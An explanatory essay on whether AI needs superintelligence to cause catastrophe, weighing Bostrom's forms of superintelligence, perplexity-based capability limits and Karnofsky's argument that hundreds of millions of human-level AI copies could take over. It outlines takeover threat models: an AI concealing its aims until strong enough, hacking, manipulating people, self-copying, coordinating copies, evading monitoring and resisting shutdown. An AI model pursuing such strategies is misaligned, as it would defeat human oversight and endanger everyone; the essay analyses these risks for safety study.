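# Whether AI needs to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe, and whether many minds together can be a superintelligence

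## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe. Some hold that only a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks, could do so. Others think that systems about as capable as a person could cause one if there were enough of them, or that some catastrophes do not require an AI able to defeat everyone. Researchers also disagree about whether many coordinated AI systems, people or both can amount to a superintelligence, and whether such a group is more or less dangerous than a single mind of equal ability.

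The answer to one question changes what follows from the other. If a million copies of a human-level model could together do what a superintelligence could do, even a successful government ban on models above human level would leave the danger in place. A million copies is plausible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, that people can copy a digital system exactly, including its memories. They also calculate that if computing power grows at the past decade's rate for another decade, for every AI instance the world can run today, it could then run more instances than there are human beings. This is an extrapolation, and they acknowledge that investment may slow or that better models may need much more computing power.

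### Goal-directed systems

Both disputes are mainly about goal-directed systems, or optimisers, which choose actions because they expect those actions to bring about some outcome. A chess program is goal-directed, though only within the game, while a pocket calculator is not goal-directed at all. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) emphasises persistence, meaning that a goal-directed system keeps pursuing its goal rather than producing one response and stopping.

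The definition doesn't require consciousness. Many researchers follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises this roughly as the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only the question of how well one can model its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses that idea to quantify goal-directedness. One picks a candidate goal, writes it as a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), derives how a system pursuing that goal would tend to behave, and checks how well this predicts the actual system's behaviour. On this measure, goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and better prediction means more of it.

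In 2023, it was unclear how goal-directed AI systems would become, and one researcher suggested in an interview for the *Review* that goals might come less naturally to language models than to systems trained by trial and error. Developers have since worked to make language models more goal-directed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a growing class of AI agents, which are language models equipped with memory, a web browser and other tools so that they can pursue a goal with much less human help.

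### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that is about as capable as a single person at most intellectual work. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Genewein and colleagues define as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks.

The term "human-level" is ambiguous. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that it leaves open which people the machine must match, at which tasks, and whether it may cost any amount to run or only as much as a person's wages. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way of adding up the scores. That seems right as an objection to using the term in a theorem.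 It is a weaker objection to arguments about risk, which seldom depend on exactly how capable the person in the comparison is.

A greater difficulty is that real systems' abilities are uneven, or "jagged" in the field's usual word. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found much the same weak spots in every system it profiled. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of view) were among the weakest.

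An average score can hide uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored models on ten cognitive domains and put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to human-level generality, but a model that scores 57% overall can be much stronger in some domains than in others. Even a score of 100% would not mean that a model was merely equal to a person. As the *Superintelligence Reading Group* guide observes, the first machine that is at least as good as people at every mental skill will be far better than they are at many of those skills, and predictions about "human-level" machines may come true before any machine strictly fits that description. "Human-level" is therefore an approximate term, and a system may have a particular dangerous skill well before it reaches that level.

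### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom generally defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest. AlphaGo does not qualify because, although it plays the board game Go better than any person, it does not outperform people in other fields. Bostrom then distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain on fast hardware. Running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of human thinking.

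The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, following the book, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. People can do intellectual work that other animals cannot do at all, and speeding up a chimpanzee's brain would presumably not enable it to learn algebra. A quality superintelligence would compare to people roughly as people compare to other animals.

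A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present mind or organisation across many general domains. A scientific field staffed by millions of AI copies would qualify if it far outdid every existing institution at research, engineering, strategy and much else. This form does best on parallelisable work, which people or machines can divide into parts, do at the same time and then combine. *Superintelligence 5*, a later instalment of the same reading guide, uses an internet search to show how this differs from speed. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster will find a fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one.

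Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but could eventually do the same things, because each could build the others. If he is right, lacking some ability today doesn't by itself make a collective safe. But gaining that ability might take a long time, which would give people longer to respond.

The bar for a collective superintelligence is much higher than the bar for an individual one. The EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's threshold as performance that vastly outstrips any current cognitive system, including today's companies, states and scientific communities. He ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century, and remarks that present humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standard of the Pleistocene. A single AI could far outperform every living person in every field and still be worse than a large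 pharmaceutical company at developing drugs, and worse than other big organisations at their own work. That AI would be a superintelligence by the general definition, but the company would not be one by the collective definition, even in drug development, where it beats the AI. "Superintelligent" therefore does not refer to a single level of power. Bostrom sets the collective threshold above existing organisations because a threshold they already met would pick out nothing new.

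### Where to set the bar

Genewein and colleagues avoid the mismatch by applying the same high standard to individuals and groups. They say a superintelligence must reliably outperform, in virtually all domains, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster. The group of experts is about the size of a large corporation or a whole specialised research field.

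The standard is defined by what people can do, so fixing their tools at 2010 keeps it from rising as tools improve. Without a fixed date, in the extreme case, a team could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also accept that a system that matched experts in everything, without exceeding them in anything, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, somewhere between human-level AI and their own standard.

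Three candidates show how much turns on the choice.

| Candidate | Far above any one person in nearly every field | Far above every present organisation (Bostrom's collective form) | Above tens of thousands of experts with ten years (Genewein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company | Arguably, in many fields | No | No |
| A million copies of a human-level AI | Yes as a group, if they coordinate; no as single copies | Uncertain | Uncertain |
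| One AI far above every person | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The company fails both of the stricter bars almost by definition, although AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* allows that corporations are superintelligent in a limited sense. The million copies are harder to classify. If the human team is twenty thousand experts, it does 200,000 years of work in ten years. A million copies working at ordinary human speed would match that in about ten weeks. On labour alone, the copies clear the bar, including the demand for a tenfold gain in speed. But a copy at the level of the median person is not an expert, and some problems can't be split into a million pieces. Genewein and colleagues lean towards counting such a group as a superintelligence if it is large enough and each copy also runs orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to argue otherwise, even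 if every member is at human level.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

"Catastrophe" needs as much care, because debates run together three outcomes that make different demands on an AI system.

In a takeover, AI systems gain control against people's will, and people cannot reverse it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses this under "active" loss of control, which would probably require AI systems to evade oversight, carry out long plans, and stop people from taking countermeasures. Most of the older literature concerns this outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) names Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith among those who describe AI systems seizing control rapidly.

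A mass-casualty event is a single incident that kills or injures a great many people, though it may leave human institutions intact. Under a 2025 California statute on large AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a risk is catastrophic if one incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must involve an AI model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

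Fifty casualties is far short of human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster is not enough to show that it could cause extinction. Human populations are scattered and adaptable, so an argument for extinction also has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

In a gradual loss of control, people lose influence over their institutions step by step, with no decisive event, as AI systems take over work, decisions and cultural life. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI and without any overtly hostile system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models one route, in which AI displaces human labour until people can no longer earn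 enough to live on. No single agent is responsible, so evaluators have no single system to test against a capability threshold.

Some writers would not call such a process a catastrophe. Ord, for example, reserves the word for a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), replies that this usage overlooks a causal path in which lesser harms accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. In her account, the end can still be sudden, caused by a shock that a healthier society would have survived, so a catastrophe can be both gradual and abrupt. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes the gradual accounts for their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose their power.

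### Ability and motive

Being able to cause an outcome is different from being disposed to cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for an active loss of control: AI systems have the necessary capabilities, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people have deployed them where they have or can gain the opportunity to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also separates what a system can do from how often and why it does it, and warns that the science of measuring either is immature.

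The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which an AI agent was skilled but did not learn the goal its trainers intended. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still get through the level, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The agent had no malice, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a catastrophe would not require malice either, because a badly specified objective, a reckless deployment or a harmful user could be enough. Some theorists add that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

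People can also supply the motive. A model that helps someone build a weapon may have no aim beyond answering the request, and the relevant ability is then what the person and the model can do together. Opportunity depends on what the model can access. The same model could do far less harm in a customer-service chat than with access to cloud computing, where it might start new machines or copy itself.

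## The view that only an AI far beyond human ability could defeat humanity

Those who think the decisive danger begins at superintelligence argue that an AI would need a very large advantage in ability to overcome humanity's strong starting position. There are about eight billion people, they have bodies, and they control the armies, courts, power stations and data centres. An AI of roughly human ability would start with none of this, and would run on hardware that people own and can switch off. On this view, an AI would have to win in ways that people could neither foresee nor counter. The claim is about takeover, and leaves open whether a less capable system could cause a mass-casualty event or contribute to a gradual loss of control.

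### What superintelligence would add

Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that a measure of intelligence means little by itself. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. He therefore identifies six tasks that would matter in a struggle for control, and says an AI that is far better at any of them has a "cognitive superpower".

| Superpower | What the AI does far better than people | What this adds |
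|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Research on improving AI, including itself | A route to the other five |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting and anticipating opponents | Success at distant goals despite opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, and influence over governments and companies |
| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money and control of machinery |
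| Technology research | Inventing and designing | Weapons and tools that existing forces cannot match |
| Economic productivity | Profitable intellectual work | Money for equipment, services and influence |

The superpowers also reinforce one another. An AI has no hands, but it can use money or persuasion to get people to act for it. Strategising matters most for timing. Holden Karnofsky, summarising Bostrom's list in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, writes that strategising includes making sure never to attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop.

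Bostrom adds that an agent's power over the future depends on how its abilities compare with those of other agents whose goals conflict with its own. This weakens the case for fearing any fixed level of ability. An AI that finds software flaws better than every human expert would have a huge advantage if no other AI existed, but a much smaller one if defenders had already used similar systems to fix the flaws.

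### Obey, bargain or seize

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, considers an AI that has concluded that controlling the world would help it achieve its aims, and describes how its best strategy might change as it grows stronger. A weak AI might obey, since resistance would get it shut down or retrained. An AI about as powerful as humanity might make deals, because a fight would be damaging and it could easily lose. Only an AI much stronger than humanity would gain more by taking control than by trading, since it could get what it wants without people's consent.

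This view explains reasonably well when a takeover would succeed, but less well when an AI would attempt one. Human groups of roughly equal strength go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon points out that war destroys lives and resources, so there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway because they misjudge each other's strength, or because neither can trust the other to keep to a settlement once the balance of power shifts. Both problems could arise with AI. Developers can replace a system within months, so it might have reason to act early even if it would probably lose, and it could do a lot of damage before it was defeated.

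The argument also switches from an AI's power to its intelligence. In this argument, an AI at "our power level" bargains and a "sufficiently capable" one seizes control, but capability is only one source of power. A system of ordinary ability would be very powerful if it already ran a country's electricity grid and much of its army. Concluding that the danger starts at superintelligence requires the further assumption that differences in intelligence outweigh differences in numbers, position and resources.

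### The chimpanzee comparison

People usually support this view by comparing humans with chimpanzees. AISafety.info argues that people have power over chimpanzees because people are smarter. If all the chimpanzees in the world banded together against an equal number of people, the people would still win, despite being physically weaker. Assuming equal numbers rules out the explanation that people would win because they vastly outnumber chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, so a fairly modest difference between brains seems to have led to an enormous difference in power.

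The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), that people dominate other animals mainly because they learn from one another and accumulate knowledge over generations, until each person relies on techniques that nobody could have invented alone. One of his cases is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They were no less intelligent than the Aboriginal people who lived well there, but they died, partly because they ate a local plant without knowing how to make it safe.

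Experimental evidence also supports this. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better at social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that an early human advantage lies in learning from others, though it doesn't show that adults reason no better than apes, since two-year-olds are still developing.

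The historical record also favours Henrich's explanation. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands that could not have threatened chimpanzees as a species. Human brains have changed little since then, but knowledge, organisation and population have grown enormously.

If Henrich is right, the comparison supports worries about large numbers of AI systems more than it supports the idea that one brilliant AI could defeat a civilisation. Large numbers of AI systems could share what they learn far more easily than people can, and might gain power much as people did. Individual ability must reach some minimum before numbers and culture help, since chimpanzees would never have built a civilisation however many of them there were. But people are already above that minimum, and a human-level AI would be too. The comparison provides no evidence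 of a second threshold, above human ability, that an AI must cross before it can defeat people.

### Sufficient or necessary

Most of the well-known arguments support the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but not the claim that only a superintelligence could. AISafety.info compares a superintelligence to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player can't predict Carlsen's moves but can predict that he will win. The website acknowledges that this reasoning requires a large and complex space of strategies, with room for surprisingly good ones. It would fail for noughts and crosses, where a careful child can force a draw against anyone. The real world is surely more like chess in this respect, but that only helps to show that a much better player would win, not how much better the player has to be.

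The best-known book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argues that a superintelligence would be sufficient for catastrophe. It claims that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose a system's goals precisely. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it pursue goals, and those goals are unlikely to be the intended ones. In their view, even if it hated no one, a superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and it would win the resulting conflict.

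Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that every AI below superintelligence is safe. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and does terrible harm to humanity before it becomes superintelligent. They also want an international authority to monitor computing power, and suggest that owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 should require supervision. They set the limit this low because nobody knows how to calculate how much computing power would be fatal.

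Anyone who claims that only an AI far beyond human ability could defeat humanity has to show that people's advantages would defeat any less capable AI. The strongest argument is that a takeover is much harder than a successful attack. The AI must avoid detection while it prepares, overcome every government that responds, and afterwards keep power stations and chip factories running without willing human help. At each stage, an AI near human level would face opponents who are about as clever as it is, greatly outnumber it, and have AI systems of their own. An AI somewhat better than people at planning might get through one stage but would be unlikely to get through all three.

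The argument for this view is strong if humanity faces a single AI of about human ability. It is weaker if there are so many copies that people no longer outnumber them, or if the defenders' AI systems side with the attackers. Cold Takes rejects the view, arguing that AI systems of human ability could win if there were enough of them.

### Limits on what a model may be able to do

Several policy proposals nevertheless use superintelligence as their main threshold. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans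 at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together, or whether a large group of lesser systems would count as superintelligence.

OpenAI has long treated superintelligence as a special case. In 2023, its leaders' *Governance of superintelligence* argued against holding "technology far below this bar" to standards similar to those for superintelligence. Two years later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called for minimal additional regulation of AI about as capable as the systems of the time. These positions concern where regulators should concentrate. Someone could hold them and still believe that weaker systems carry serious risks, if they thought existing law could deal with those risks.

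On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding, a warning Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they do not specify where that limit should be, who would check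 compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To score the model, they take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

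loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random among four options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from this process, and that other training methods mainly harness it.

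Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan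 concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, which is a serious fault in a safety limit.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training to worsen the loss figure without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which one could surely build but which would be bad at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also expects companies facing a cap on pretraining to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

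Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, so the dispute is partly about how much it misses. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this from models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of public models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity despite being almost three years apart, which suggests that perplexity can miss more than Ivanov estimates. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at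 which level of perplexity, so regulators could not use even an accurate perplexity score to determine where dangerous abilities begin.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and verify the figures.

### Limits on models and the number of copies

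A model's perplexity and its score on a capability index are the same whether one copy is running or a million. A limit on either measure would let a company run as many copies of a permitted model as it could afford. It might also encourage the company to do so, since chips that it could not use to train a better model would be available to run the current one. If the computing power needed to run each copy halved every year, the same chips could run eight times as many copies after three years without breaching the limit.

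This is a problem even by Altman and Brockman's own test, which is whether people can still monitor what models do. People who can follow one agent's work can't read the output of a million agents, even if each agent's reasoning is simple.

Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up research partly reflects how many AIs are working, because a larger workforce of AI researchers will usually get more done. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring that number. Anthropic reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power among uses. These figures would help outsiders notice a rapidly growing population of AI workers, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's restriction on chips would cap that population, because every copy needs hardware to run on.

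## The view that human-level AI in large numbers would be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. In 2022 he argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems no more capable than people could also do it if there were enough of them and they acted together. By "defeat" he means a takeover in which AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed him about this view in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

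### From one trained system to hundreds of millions

Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 someone develops an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. The danger arises because developing such a system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Training a language model means passing trillions of tokens through it and repeatedly adjusting it, whereas a working copy processes only the tokens its job requires. When training ends, the developer still has the computers and can use them to run many copies.

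His figures come from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing human-level AI would need partly by comparing it with the human brain. He assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for running one copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing used to train the system could therefore run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. Cotra's central estimate of the computing needed to run it is about ten times higher than the figure used here. Karnofsky says using her central estimates throughout would still give a larger population, though at a later date.

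Three hundred million copies is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. The copies can also work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they would work as many hours as roughly 1.3 billion full-time employees.

Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as a starting point, at which people of working age would still outnumber them by about 17 to 1. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, and its earnings could pay for more hardware. The copies could also work out how to run more of themselves on the same chips. He thinks their population could quickly reach billions and their economy could become at least as big as the human one.

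The argument depends heavily on this growth. For now, people would have to make the chips and build the power stations needed to go from hundreds of millions of copies to billions. The AI systems would have to behave well, or at least avoid discovery, until that work was done.

### What the argument assumes

Even a very large population of human-level AIs would take over only if running a copy took little compute compared with training, the copies shared an aim hostile to people, they could coordinate, and people failed to switch off the hardware.

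Karnofsky takes the running cost from Cotra and argues, in an appendix he calls speculative, that people might fail to switch the systems off. He assumes that the systems share an aim and coordinate, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" developers keep producing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves whether this would happen to later posts. A footnote says that AI systems could coordinate by emailing each other, but rebels need more than a way to communicate. They also have to agree on a plan, trust one another to carry it out, and keep it secret until they act.

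He starts with ability because he thinks very few things could end human civilisation if they tried. He argues that people who are about to create another one should therefore ask why it *wouldn't* be dangerous. This is a fair argument for caution, but it includes no estimate of how likely a takeover is.

### If each copy costs more to run

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If each needs 100 times more than Karnofsky assumes, the same calculation gives 3 million copies running for a year, somewhat more than the US armed forces. If each needs 10,000 times more, it gives 30,000, fewer than Google employs. Three million tireless workers could do a great deal of damage, but there would be far fewer of them than humans.

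Costs that high looked realistic in early 2025. OpenAI's o3, one of a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, cost about $3,000 a task at its most expensive setting. Critics pointed out that Karnofsky's scenario is much less plausible if the first human-level systems are that expensive to run. Toby Ord explained why in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If a model needs 100 times more computing for each piece of work, a given stock of chips can run only 1% as many copies.

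GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes this from a case in which developers use the extra reasoning during training, to produce material for the next model to learn from. Much of the cost would then move back into training, and the finished model might be cheap to run, as Karnofsky's argument requires.

Costs have also fallen quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software together reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. In *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. After two years, a $3,000 task would cost about $190 at the fourfold rate and about $18 at the 13-fold rate.

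These trends are for a fixed level of performance, and the first human-level system will probably be expensive because it will be new. But they suggest how long high costs would limit the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which combines better chips, better software and growing investment, rises about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could run Karnofsky's 300 million copies two years after building a system that was 100 times too expensive, and four years after building one that was 10,000 times too expensive. It would take longer if they used the extra computing for bigger models or research, as Genewein and colleagues think they may. High running costs would give people time to prepare but would not rule out the scenario.

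For present language models, the ratio of training computing to running computing is also much smaller than in Karnofsky's numbers. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about three times as much computing to process a token in training as in use. If developers train a model on 30 trillion tokens, the same computing would let it process about 90 trillion tokens in use. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, equates eight hours of human thinking with about 240,000 tokens. On that basis, 90 trillion tokens equal about a million years of eight-hour days. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour, or between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. That reduces the total to between 30,000 and 300,000 years. This rough calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which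 adds to the computing needed for training, but the result is far below 300 million.

Other estimates made in this way are also lower than Karnofsky's. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects that the hardware used to train a powerful future model could run "millions of instances of it", each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at those speeds would do as much work as 10 million to 100 million people.

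However, the computing used in one training run no longer limits how many copies a company can run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. At that rate, they would produce 90 trillion tokens in about five days.

### How many AI workers existing hardware could run

Counting the hardware companies actually have is therefore more informative. Epoch AI divided OpenAI's daily output of tokens by the number needed for a day of human work and got about 7 million "digital workers". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) used a similar method for AI researchers and got about 20 million. It assumed a lower daily output than Epoch AI did, but also fewer tokens for each day of work.

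Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run on all the chips manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of memory those chips need. Other estimates start from the human brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) divides the world's AI computing power by the estimated computing power of a brain, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) projects how many lasting digital minds could be active at once if they received a very small share of all computing.

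| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one worker or mind | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One training run, around 2036 | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 300 million for a year |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's, late 2025 | Tokens for a day of human work | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | OpenAI's, 2026 | About 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million (2 million to 200 million) |
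| Li and Bye, leading models | Chips made worldwide, 2025–2027 | One agent running continuously | 33 million to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | The same chips | One agent running continuously | 1.9 billion |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | AI computing worldwide, 2024 | One brain's worth of raw computing | About 1 million |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 0.01% or 0.1% of computing, 2030 | A small language model or a whole brain | 60,000 to 400 million |

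The estimates differ widely mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as one worker. For the same OpenAI hardware, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers based on tokens, but only about 100,000 when it assumed that each worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. Estimates based on the brain are also very uncertain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* describes its total as a limit on what the hardware could support, not a count of existing minds.

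Li and Bye's figure for leading models is between a tenth and slightly over half of Karnofsky's 300 million. Since the agents never stop, they could work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If data centres open on time, numbers like those Karnofsky imagined for 2036 could therefore be reached before 2030. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would become 300 million in about two and a half years.

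But these are not yet the workers Karnofsky describes, who can do nearly everything a remote employee can. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. Even a hundred million agents would still have any weakness they all share, however much other work they do.

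No single developer controls all this hardware, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Karnofsky's calculation is for one developer running copies of one system. A worldwide total includes many different systems working for rival owners, and it is harder to see why they would all share an aim.

### Bodies, the off switch and warning signs

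In Cold Takes, Karnofsky answers the obvious objection that AI systems have no bodies by arguing that they could get people to act for them, operate machines remotely and earn money. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, a threat that would surely worry us.

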